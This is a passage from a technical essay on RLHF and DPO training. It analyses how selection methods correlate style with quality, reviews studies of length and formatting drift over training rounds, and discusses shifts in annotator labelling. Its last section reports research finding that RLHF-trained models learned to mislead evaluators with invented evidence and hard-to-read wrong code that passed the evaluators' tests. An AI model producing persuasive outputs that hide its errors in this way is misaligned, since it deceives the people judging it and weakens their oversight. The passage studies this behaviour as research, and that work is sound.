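The variance v is 0.56 for three draws and 0.34 for ten. The table also includes pairs with one response from the first policy and one from the best-of-n policy.

| n | Rise in average quality and style | Correlation, both responses new | Apparent effect, both new | Apparent effect, one old and one new |
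|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.09 | −0.49 | −0.19 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 1.25 | −0.54 | −0.24 | 0.68 |

The negative correlation is a selection effect. A response can win by being very good or very stylised, and the winners all have fairly high combined scores for quality and style. Among responses with about the same combined score, those with more style have lower quality. Similarly, if a college admits students on the sum of their grades and sporting ability, the two may be negatively correlated among its students even if they are unrelated among applicants.

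At n = 3 the apparent effect almost vanishes, and a causal discovery algorithm that tests for simple associations might omit the arrow from style to the label, even though the annotators' preference for style has not changed. At n = 10 the annotators appear to dislike style. The same ten-sample policy gives an apparent effect of 0.60 when its responses are paired with those of the first policy, because the gap between the two policies' averages then outweighs the negative correlation within the new policy. A report that the style effect "reversed after round 1" would therefore be hard to interpret without a description of how the developer formed the pairs.

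The row for n = 16 uses the usual setting for Anthropic's rejection-sampling data. The correlation in that dataset may differ, since a real reward model scores many features besides quality and style and may weight these two differently. With the reward Q + 0.3S, for example, selection would act mainly on quality, and the negative correlation would be weaker.

### Why the two methods differ

Best-of-n is itself a form of exponential tilting, but with a transformed reward. Let F(r) be the proportion of the first policy's responses with a reward below r. The chance that all n − 1 competitors score lower is F(r) to the power n − 1, so the new probability density is

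π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · n · F(r)ⁿ⁻¹ = π₀(y | x) · n · exp((n − 1) · log F(r))

The policy behaves as if its reward were log F(r). This rises steeply for poor responses and levels off near zero for excellent ones, because a response that already beats 99% of its rivals can gain little from a higher score. Extra style therefore adds little to a high-quality response's reward. Under a linear reward, another unit of style multiplies a response's probability by the same factor at every level of quality, so no trade-off between style and quality appears.

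Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* exactly when the two methods give the same policy for a single output. The reward must have a maximum value, and F(r) must decline exponentially below it, which makes log F(r) a straight line. Normally distributed rewards do not meet these conditions, so the two calculations disagree here.

Other results seem at first to contradict the table. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n and KL-constrained optimisation become equivalent for long responses. They assumed that the language model chooses each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones and rewards add up over neighbouring positions. *Tail-Aware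 Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes the two policies as close when rewards are bounded and some regularity assumptions hold.

These theorems concern a different limit, in which the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the length of the response. At 0.05 units of KL divergence per token, a 200-token response would need about 22,000 samples, not 10 or 16. In Balasundaram and Rameshwar's version, the divergence between the two policies also vanishes only after it is divided by the response length. This measure therefore excludes any difference that grows more slowly than the length, which can include a difference in the spread of total reward.

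Two policies can be close in KL divergence and still have very different correlations between style and quality. For continuous rewards, best-of-10 has a divergence of log 10 − 0.9 ≈ 1.40 from the first policy. The tilted policy with the same divergence has an average reward of 2.37, compared with 2.18 for best-of-10. Yang and colleagues show how to convert such a shortfall in reward into a KL divergence between the two policies, which here is only 0.23. Yet the correlation between quality and style is zero under the tilted policy and −0.49 under best-of-10.

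Average reward is therefore a poor guide to whether two training methods pair style with quality in the same way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tested both methods with learned reward models. With each method, the gain in gold reward grew in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The methods could still pair style with quality differently despite this shared scaling.

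A developer could, however, use the procedure in that work to answer the question for a real policy. To approximate exponential tilting without training, the researchers sampled 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and weighted each one by its exponentiated reward. If the developer scored such samples for quality and style, they could calculate the weighted covariance of the two scores, repeat this with best-of-n weights, and see how the correlation would change before training the policy. Very strong optimisation would put most of the weight on a few samples, so the estimate would be reliable only for moderate optimisation.

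### Other distributions and other rewards

Some of these results do not require normal distributions. The formula for the apparent effect requires only that utility be linear in the two features. If Q and S start independent and the reward is the sum of a quality term and a style term, exponential tilting keeps them independent whatever their distributions. The constant variances, and therefore the figure of 0.63, do depend on the features being normal and the reward being linear.

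The same pattern appears in a simpler example. Suppose a response is either good or bad and either has a list or does not, with all four combinations equally common. The reward model gives one point for quality and one for the list. Tilting with β = 1 raises both the share of good responses and the share with lists from 50% to 73%. The two features remain independent, but the variance of each falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Best-of-3, with ties broken at random, raises both shares to 78% and gives the features a correlation of −0.19. The correlation is negative whenever log F(r) is concave, as it is for most familiar distributions and not only for normal features, although the exact figures differ.

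The assumption that the reward is linear matters more. Suppose the reward model gives a bonus to answers that are both good and well formatted, so that r = Q + S + 0.2QS. With β = 1, tilting produces a correlation of 0.2 within the new policy and raises the apparent effect of style to 0.50, even if no pair compares answers from different policy versions. A reward that levels off at high totals makes the correlation negative.

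The reward's scale can have this effect too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) converts rewards to percentiles, which are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the first policy. On that scale, a variant of best-of-n with a random number of samples nearly matches the tilted policy. Strong optimisation with a KL penalty and percentile rewards should therefore produce a negative correlation like the one in the table for best-of-n. The algorithm matters less than how much the reward rises when an already very good response improves further.

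Using raw length as the style score causes a different problem. If the logarithm of length is normally distributed, a reward that increases linearly with the number of words has no optimum under a KL penalty. This is because exp(r/β) grows faster than the probability of long responses declines, so the weights add up to infinity. A cap on length restores an optimum, but the policy may then produce many responses at or near the cap. If the style score is the logarithm of length, the calculation for normal distributions still applies.

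### Style features that almost every response has

Lists and bold headings are either present or absent in a response, so a policy can't use them more often once every response has them. With a bonus of half a point for lists and β = 0.5, as in the earlier example of bullet points, tilting multiplies the odds of a list by 2.7. If the developer uses each new policy as the reference for the next round and the bonus stays the same, each round multiplies the odds by 2.7 again.

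| Policy | Responses with a list | Pairs in which only one response has a list |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 30% | 42% |
| After round 1 | 54% | 50% |
| After round 2 | 76% | 36% |
| After round 3 | 90% | 19% |
| After round 4 | 96% | 8% |

The last column is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses with a list. It rises at first because pairs differ most often when half of all responses have a list. By the fourth round, 10,000 comparisons contain about 800 pairs in which only one response has a list, down from 4,200 at the start. Only those pairs give direct evidence about whether annotators like lists. If the pairs are otherwise similar, the margin of error on the list effect is about 2.3 times as wide as at the start.

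The 8% figure is a maximum because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If the policy always used lists for 96% of prompts and never for the other 4%, no pair would differ in list use. The few pairs that do differ may also be unusual, because they probably come from prompts for which the policy uses lists only some of the time. One example is a request for advice in the form of a letter, where annotators may dislike lists for reasons that do not apply to other prompts.

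A developer who finds no significant list effect in round 4 may have too few pairs in which only one response uses a list, even if neither the annotators nor the correlation has changed. The reward model also has few such pairs to learn from, so its score for lists will depend largely on older comparisons or on how it generalises from other features.

### Style in near ties

Style can gain influence over the labels even when it stays uncorrelated with quality. If ΔQ and ΔS are independent, the variance of the utility difference is

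Var(ΔU) = Var(ΔQ) + 0.09 · Var(ΔS)

Under the first policy, both variances on the right are 2, and style accounts for 0.18 of a total of 2.18, or 8%. Suppose a later policy gets nearly every answer right, so that Var(ΔQ) falls to 0.5, while its answers vary in style as much as before. Style's share rises to 0.18 out of 0.68, or 26%.

These shares do not require normal distributions, but if the features are normal, the effect on individual comparisons is also easy to calculate. The response with higher utility has lower quality in 9% of pairs under the first policy and 17% under the later one. Annotators still give style the same weight, but quality differences are smaller, so style decides more comparisons. The lower-quality responses that win this way are only slightly worse than their rivals, but together they give the next reward model more examples in which the response with the preferred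 style beats the one with higher quality.

The logistic slope on style also increases, from 0.22 to 0.27, because unmeasured quality varies less and so flattens the curve less. The slope on the utility scale is 0.30 under both policies. An analyst who compared only the logistic slopes could conclude that annotators had started to care more about style, even though neither their rule nor the correlation between style and quality had changed.

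Best-of-n training by itself makes close comparisons more common. A pair is close here if its utilities differ by less than half a point, which gives the weaker response at least a 38% chance of winning. About 27% of pairs from the first policy are close, compared with about 37% from the best-of-10 policy. Tilting with a linear reward leaves the figure at 27% if both responses come from the same version of the policy.

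However, style's share need not rise in every programme. If a policy's answers become more alike and the variances in quality and style fall by the same proportion, the share stays at 8%, even though nearly all pairs are close. If style becomes uniform first, the share falls, for example to about 2% when Var(ΔS) is 0.5 and Var(ΔQ) is still 2. Llama 2 lost more variety on factual questions than in creative writing, so style's influence on the labels could have risen for some kinds of prompt and fallen for others within the same batch.

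## Length and formatting measured over successive training rounds

Several research teams have tracked style over successive training rounds in experiments much simpler than the production programmes. AI systems supplied nearly all the labels, so these experiments can show drift in the policy but not changes in human judgement.

Most of these studies use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes each preferred response more likely, relative to the reference policy π₀, than the rejected one. The trained policy π has an implicit reward, β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which can score new responses. In each round of iterative DPO, the latest policy writes the responses and a labeller picks a preferred and a rejected one. The newly trained policy is then both the starting point and the reference for the next round.

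### Length with and without a penalty

One round of training can make responses much longer. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained small models on two sets of human-labelled comparisons, Anthropic's dialogues and the TL;DR summaries. Preferred responses were on average only 5% longer than rejected ones in the dialogues and 8% longer in the summaries. Yet the trained policies wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data, and lowering β made the responses longer still.

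In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds. A fixed reward model, Starling-RM-34B, labelled the new responses. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Preview. The benchmark gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which uses a regression to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

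Without a length penalty, responses after round 3 averaged about 5,600 characters, compared with 2,049 for GPT-4 Preview. The raw win rate was 57.6% and the length-controlled rate 45.5%. The paper's text also gives a length-controlled rate of 12% for this model, but that appears to be the gap between the two rates. The original model's rates were 12.4% and 17.7%, so training raised the raw rate by 45 points and the length-controlled rate by 28. Length therefore explains a substantial part of the apparent improvement, but less than half. The adjustment is less certain when nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, because the regression then has few pairs of similar length.

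The same training with a length penalty in rounds 2 and 3 ended at a response length of 2,045 characters, with a raw win rate of 50.3% and a length-controlled rate of 50.5%. The penalty adds 0.02 points to the preferred response's lead in the DPO loss for each token by which it is longer. A preferred response that is 100 tokens longer therefore starts two points ahead. This gives it an 88% probability of being preferred before the policy has changed, so training does little to make it more likely. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, it starts two points behind, and training raises its likelihood strongly.

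The first round had no penalty in either version. It used existing responses from a public dataset and ended at 2,058 characters, so most of the growth to 5,600 came in the two rounds that used the policy's own responses.

Length also grew when a model judged its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote four responses to each prompt, scored them out of five and was trained on the best and worst. The labeller therefore changed each round along with the policy. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs, but responses still more than doubled in length.

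*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a similar procedure for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an added step that trains the model's judging. The researchers prevented what they call a "length explosion" by choosing the shortest response with a score close to the highest as the winner of each pair, and the longest response with a score close to the lowest as the loser.

| Training run | Length at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Final raw win rate | Final length-controlled win rate |
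|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, no penalty | 1,376 | 2,058 | – | about 5,600 | – | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, with penalty | 1,376 | 2,058 | 1,938 | 2,045 | – | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | – | – | 20.4% | – |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, with length control | 1,943 | 1,949 | 2,001 | 2,064 | 2,003 | 39.5% | 39.4% |

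Lengths are in characters, the unit AlpacaEval uses. The runs started from different models, so their win rates are not comparable. In both runs with length control, the length-controlled win rate kept rising while length barely changed, so models can improve over several rounds without producing longer responses.

### Whether quality rose with length

None of the papers on these runs reports how length correlated with independently measured quality in each round. Some do report scores on tests with known answers, which don't depend on a judge's preferences. As Yuan and colleagues' model grew wordier, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%, and its score on factual questions fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. The researchers suggest that their training prompts had little to do with such tasks.

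Controlling length did not prevent a similar decline. In the run with a length penalty, GSM8K accuracy fell from 73.7% after round 1 to 65.8% after round 3, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% to 50.5%. A developer who watched only length and the win rate would have missed the loss. GSM8K uses different prompts from AlpacaEval, so the drop does not show that the chat answers got worse. The apparent style effect also depends on whether the longer of two answers to the same prompt tends to be better, which a single average for each model version cannot show.

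Human evaluations are rare. Yuan and colleagues blindly compared each version's answers to 50 prompts with a baseline model's, and later versions won by larger margins, which agrees with GPT-4's verdicts. But the later answers were also much longer, and Yuan and colleagues did not adjust for length, so they may have favored long answers, as GPT-4 does.

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) compares models trained with different rewards. Human experts rated the models' answers from 1 to 5, and their ranking closely matched an AI judge's. The main exception was the model trained with the reward model GRM-llama-3B, which wrote far more words than the others. The experts ranked it second to last because they found its answers bloated with unnecessary information. The experiment covers one training run per reward rather than successive rounds,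 but it suggests that AI judges may be least reliable about the policies whose style has drifted furthest.

Human annotators also seem to favour length less strongly than GPT-4 does. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that preferred responses were 20% longer than rejected ones in a dataset labelled by users of a public chatbot comparison site, and 36% longer in one labelled by GPT-4. Drift might therefore be slower with human annotators. However, the two datasets contain different responses, so the gap could arise because length correlates differently with quality in each dataset rather than because the judges differ.

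### Balancing winners and losers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, measured length in the comparisons themselves, which comes closer to measuring the apparent style effect. Their method, DICE, starts with a model already trained with DPO and uses its implicit reward to label responses. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become the winner and the loser.

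In the first round, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. The researchers then subtracted a fixed amount of reward per character and searched for the amount that brought the average gap closest to zero. At 0.023 per character the gap was −21. They tested the effect of this penalty on Zephyr-7B by training it for one round on the new pairs:

| Penalty per character | Average response length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
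|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| 0.046 | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Zephyr's length-controlled win rate had been 12.7% before this training, so the uncorrected pairs barely improved it. The balanced pairs raised it by six points. Doubling the penalty made the responses very short and lost most of that gain.

When the average gap is zero, length no longer predicts the label, so the apparent style effect in the training pairs is zero, but the direct effect may not be. If better answers to a prompt tend to be longer, the corrected reward must penalise length at fixed quality to bring the gap to zero. The method therefore offsets a correlation in the responses by changing the labelling rule. The right amount of change depends on how much of the original gap reflected quality, which Chen and colleagues had no way to measure.

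Balanced pairs may also fail to hold length steady in later rounds. For the Llama 3 version of DICE, the raw win rate was 0.7 points above the length-controlled rate after round 1 and 3.4 points above it after round 2. The wider gap could mean that answers were growing longer again, even though DICE recalculates its length penalty in each round. The researchers saw no continuous improvement beyond three rounds.

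### Lists and bold text in online training

Zhang and colleagues introduced a known formatting bias into a reward model and traced its effects on the policy. They first removed every comparison that contained a list from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and trained a reward model on the rest. Given pairs of responses that were identical except for the list, this model scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. They then added a few comparisons in which the response with a list always won.

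| Added comparisons, as a share of the data | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text (separate test) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The full dataset had 71,600 comparisons, so 0.7% is 500 at most. These comparisons probably had such a large effect because the filtered data contained no other evidence about lists. In a late round of RLHF, when few pairs differ in their use of lists, a small number of careless or unusual labels might also determine how the next reward model scores lists.

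Zhang and colleagues next used several of these reward models to train Llama-3-8B-it with offline DPO, in which the starting policy writes all the responses before training begins. Lists and bold text became more common under every reward model, including the one trained without biased comparisons. They conclude that filtering the reward model's data is not enough. A likely reason is that formatting was correlated with something else the reward model scored highly.

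One comparison of offline and online training used a reward model biased towards both lists and bold text, and a starting policy that used less formatting. Offline DPO trained on all 60,000 prompts at once. Online iterative DPO used 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, with new responses from the latest policy each time, so the reward model scored the same number of responses for each method. After one round, the online policy used lists and bold text about as often as the offline policy did after training on three times as many prompts. After all three rounds, it used them considerably more. Proximal policy optimisation, which also trains on fresh responses, amplified the bias more than offline DPO too.

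Fresh responses may not be the whole explanation, because the online version also updated its reference policy in every round. With exact optimisation, a fixed reward r and the same β, three such rounds give

π₃(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(3r(x, y) / β)

This is the policy that a single round would produce if β were a third as large. The online policy could therefore move further from the starting point, and an offline run with a smaller β might have narrowed the gap. The experiment is good evidence that online training, as developers usually run it, amplifies formatting biases more than offline training does, but it does not separate the effect of fresh responses from that of a moving reference.

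### When drift builds up, stops or reverses

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drift depends on carrying the policy forward between rounds. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a mild trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone, then ran several cycles of DPO in which the latest model's response was always preferred to the original model's. When each cycle continued from the previous model, the trait often grew steadily stronger, in some runs until it reached an extreme. When each cycle started again from the original model, the trait mostly stayed level or faded. It grew in only one configuration, and stopped growing after the second cycle.

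These results support the view that drift builds up through the starting point and the reference as well as through the data. However, the labels were artificial, since no person or judge model chose the newer response. The experiment therefore shows what a constant preference for the latest model's style would do, but not whether annotators have that preference.

Style also changed in ways the researchers had not aimed for. In one run with the mystical tone, the average sentence became far shorter by the fourth cycle, and the responses turned into strings of repetitive statements. A developer who tracks only total length could miss this change.

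Restarting from the original model in every round would limit drift, but it would also discard what the policy learned in earlier rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) tests a compromise that uses a weighted average of earlier models as the reference model. With ordinary iterative DPO, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% in round 2 to 23.4% in round 3. The round 3 win rate was 31.6% with a simple average as the reference and 38.8% with learned weights. The decline under ordinary DPO is consistent with overoptimisation, but win rates alone cannot show whether style caused it.

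Meta's social chat models are a rare production case in which a stylistic drift partly reversed. Emoji use fell from its peak, but Nie and colleagues report that the share of responses with emojis was still more than three times as high in version 15 as in version 1. Over the same period, the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share containing lists changed much less.

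The programme's engagement trials also measure quality without the reward model. Version 12 lowered engagement depth, even though its reward model win rate against its predecessor had been 70.7% on prompts from user conversations. On prompts from internal testers, the win rate was only 43.7%. The team now treats a reward model win rate above 65% as a warning sign. But engagement trials give one result for a whole version, so even this programme's results don't show whether responses with more emojis were better or worse than other responses to the same prompt.

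## How the rule that produces the labels can change

An AI judge with fixed instructions applies the same labelling rule in every round, but people may not. The rule has changed if a pair of responses with a given quality and style now has a different chance of receiving each label. This could happen because the developer uses different annotators or instructions, because annotators learn or tire, or because their tastes shift as they read more AI text. Errors in new responses may also be harder to spot. It is less clear whether this counts as a change in the rule, because the annotators may not have changed.

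### Changed rules and near ties

In the two-feature model, annotators give quality a weight of 1 and style a weight of 0.3. If two responses are equally good and one has an extra unit of style, annotators choose the more stylised one 57% of the time. When near ties become more common, style decides more labels, but that 57% stays the same. A changed rule alters the percentages themselves, as in these invented examples:

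| What happens | Weight on quality | Weight on style | More stylised response wins, equal quality | Better response wins, equal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 1 | 0.3 | 57% | 73% |
| More near ties, same rule | 1 | 0.3 | 57% | 73% |
| Annotators choose more randomly | 0.5 | 0.15 | 54% | 62% |
| Annotators develop a stronger taste for style | 1 | 0.6 | 65% | 73% |
| Errors become harder to see | 0.5 | 0.3 | 57% | 62% |

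An analyst needs the weights on both style and quality from each round. In the last row, the weight on style is unchanged, but style matters twice as much relative to quality because the weight on quality has halved.

The measure of quality has to be accurate and come from outside the annotation, for instance from experts without a time limit. Suppose it contains random error with a variance of 0.5. If the quality differences between responses have a variance of 2, a regression on the utility scale recovers 80% of the true weight on quality. If better policies reduce the variance of the quality differences to 0.5, the regression recovers only 50%. The estimated weight then falls even though the rule hasn't changed, and responses that are nearly tied in quality look like responses whose errors have become harder for annotators to see.

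### Different annotators and instructions

Meta hired more annotators as the Llama 2 programme went on, and the new annotators may have had different tastes. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) gives an idea of how much tastes vary, using data from LMArena, a public website where users write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Caoui's model gives each user a separate weight for each feature of a response.

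Users largely agreed on the value of a model's benchmark scores but differed widely over bold text and length. The average weight on bold text was 0.10, with a standard deviation across users of 0.68, and the figures for length were 0.69 and 1.10. If the weights are normally distributed, as in the statistical model, about 44% of users prefer less bold text on an average prompt and 26% prefer shorter answers. Caoui warns that length is probably also a proxy for completeness, so the 26% figure does not measure taste alone.

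With this much variation, replacing a small team could change the rule by chance. The average weight on bold text among 20 randomly chosen users has a standard error of 0.15, which is larger than the average weight. One team might therefore like bold text and the next dislike it. With 1,000 users the standard error is 0.02, and turnover would matter little unless the newcomers came from a different population. LMArena's volunteers are unusually technical, so paid annotators may vary more or less than they do.

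New instructions can change the rule for all annotators at once. Such instructions may have contributed to the fall in emoji use in Meta's social chat models.

Replacing an automatic labeller has a similar effect. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* gives a clear example, though it concerns sorting prompts rather than labelling preferences. The share of prompts in the "instruction following" category fell sharply, largely because LMArena had switched to a different language model for the sorting. On a test set, the old model had 57% precision and 89% recall, while the new model had 89% precision and 70% recall. At these rates, the new model would put about half as many of the same prompts in the category.

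### Learning and fatigue

Annotators may get better at finding errors with practice, or they may learn shortcuts and pay less attention. A direct test would give the same people the same pairs at intervals, mixed in with new ones. The public arenas do not provide such a test. LMArena's 2024 data can be used to track individual users but contain only about two votes per person, and its 2025 data identify users only within a session. Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, publishes no user identifiers. Developers who record who labelled what, and when, are better placed to run the test.

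Changes within a session are easier to observe but hard to interpret. About 30% of LMArena's votes come after the first vote in a session. Google's Gemini models did worse in these later votes, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Users might have tired of Gemini's style, but the responses might also have changed, because the site gives both new models the winning answer from the previous vote as context. Gemini's decline was smaller when that answer had come from another Gemini model, so at least part of the change probably came from the responses.

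Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, used 137,113 votes from Compar:IA to compare votes cast after one exchange with votes cast after several. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 30.1% higher odds of winning after one exchange and 7.4% higher odds after several. Also adjusting for length and language reduced these figures to 15.8% and 3.1%.

Varied vocabulary, which a user can notice only by reading, kept most of its association with winning (16.2% and 13.7%). This pattern would make sense if people relied less on visible formatting once they had read more. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different prompts or read more carefully from the start.

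### Tastes and exposure to AI text

LMArena users saw more formatting over time. According to Caoui, the average response had 6 pieces of bold text in summer 2024 and 18 in spring and summer 2025. Average length rose from 563 to 995 tokens, and the share of responses with emojis rose from 2% to 15%. Users might grow tired of this style or come to expect it, but Caoui's estimates cannot show which, because they assume the same distribution of tastes in both periods.

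Style coefficients offer a more direct check on whether the rule has changed. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a version of the arena's ranking that adjusts for length and formatting by estimating a coefficient for each style feature. LMArena later analyzed votes from April to July 2025 and described these coefficients as "fairly stable" over time. This is some evidence against a rapid change in taste, but it covers only a few months, and the rule could change even if the coefficients don't.

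The arena's method uses relative differences, so a pair of responses with 6 and 4 pieces of bold text counts the same as a pair with 18 and 12. This makes a stable coefficient hard to interpret if the amount of bold text triples between rounds. It means that users' tastes have not changed if they respond to proportions, but that each piece now has a third of its earlier effect if they respond to the number of extra pieces.

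The coefficient can also change while tastes stay the same. In Compar:IA's votes, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 20.3% higher odds of winning when both models were in the bottom tier of the ranking, and 13.5% when both were in the top tier. It was associated with 63.7% higher odds for prompts about politics and 15.0% for prompts about education. If a site adds better models or attracts different prompts, the average effect could therefore change without any change in taste, or stay the same because the new mix offsets a real change in taste. Zilinskas and colleagues did not estimate a trend over time.

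Comparing coefficients from separate publications is even riskier. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length, but its model also adjusts for sentiment and emojis. In the French data, adding length and language to the formatting features cut the figure for bold text from 20.4% to 11.0%. A sound comparison would use the same features throughout and ask users to vote again on pairs from earlier years.

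### Responses that hide their errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to detect, using two tasks with known answers.

The first was QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators were all native English speakers, and many were teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, though few people could read all of it in that time.

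The second task was APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write tests for it. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models. One was trained on human judgements of answers and arguments on this task, the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgements, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

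| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | False-positive rate, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval, the share of outputs that evaluators judged correct, rose in all three cases, although the models were barely more accurate, if at all. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF.

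The false-positive rates are the most useful figures here because Wen and colleagues calculated them only on questions that both models got wrong. This holds correctness fixed but not every aspect of quality, since one wrong program can be closer to working than another.

The evaluators judged single outputs, whereas RLHF annotators usually compare two. To see what the programming result might mean for comparisons, suppose an annotator judges one correct and one incorrect program separately, picks the one that seems correct, and guesses when both or neither seem correct. If the annotator accepts 70% of correct programs, the rise in false positives would lower the chance of picking the correct one from 70% to 61%.

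Changes in the evaluators are unlikely to explain the increase in errors. The same people judged the models from before and after RLHF, and 71% to 90% of them, depending on the setup, made more errors when judging the later one. They did not try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models and spent slightly longer on the later model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

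After RLHF, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. They often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote, whereas before RLHF a wrong program typically failed the first test.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original paper's training setup was unrealistic. During RLHF, the question-answering model saw only the first part of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models saw none of the passage. The policy could therefore learn to sound correct even though it had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The original researchers replied that limited information is part of realistic human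 evaluation.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text was therefore not the only cause of the original result. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found milder truncation in programming, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

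The criticism is a good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF has effects this large. But the human measurements still show that the same evaluators can make many more errors when a different policy writes the responses.

### Two causal readings

These results fit two accounts of the labelling rule. In the first, the rule has changed because persuasive style has begun to influence how correct a response seems, which adds or strengthens an arrow from style to perceived quality. In the second, the rule is the same. Evaluators were always vulnerable to well-argued mistakes, and the new policy makes such mistakes more often. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) takes the second view and describes a policy that shifts towards misleading responses because they exploit existing human biases.

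The accounts differ in which part of a simple formula has changed. Let h record whether the error in a wrong answer is obvious or well hidden. Then

P(accepted | wrong, policy) = Σₕ P(accepted | wrong, h) · P(h | wrong, policy)

Suppose evaluators accept 20% of wrong answers with obvious errors and 80% of those with hidden errors. If RLHF raises the share of wrong answers with hidden errors from 35% to 75%, the false-positive rate rises from 41% to 65%, as it did with the task-specific reward. Here the mix of errors changes, but the evaluators' acceptance rate for each type stays the same. The false-positive rate would also reach 65% if the mix stayed the same and evaluators began to accept 57% of wrong answers with obvious errors.

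The design of the experiment favours the second account. Wen and colleagues assigned problems to evaluators at random and did not reveal which model had written an answer, so each evaluator judged both models' answers with the same habits. In a smaller test, training on true correctness raised false positives much less than training on the imperfect rewards did, which also supports the second account. Over a programme lasting months, however, annotators might learn to trust or suspect confident arguments, and the first account could then become true as well.

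If a developer's causal graph contains only correctness and simple measures of style, such as length, the rule that produces the labels appears to change under either account. This is because the graph omits how well errors are hidden, and the policy has changed how often they are well hidden in responses of the same quality and style.

A developer could separate the accounts by putting round 1 responses back into round 2 without telling the annotators. If the labels for the old responses stay the same, apart from random variation, the rule for responses of that kind has not changed. This test provides little evidence about hidden errors if the first policy rarely produced any.

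An experiment with edited responses would show whether the labeling rule changed between rounds. Researchers would take wrong answers, write a more persuasive version of each without correcting the error, and have the same annotators in both rounds judge one version of each, chosen at random. If the persuasive versions gained as much approval in round 1 as in round 2, the annotators' weakness for persuasive wrong answers was there from the start. A larger gain in round 2 would mean that the rule had changed. Zilinskas and colleagues likewise conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed can separate bias from real quality.

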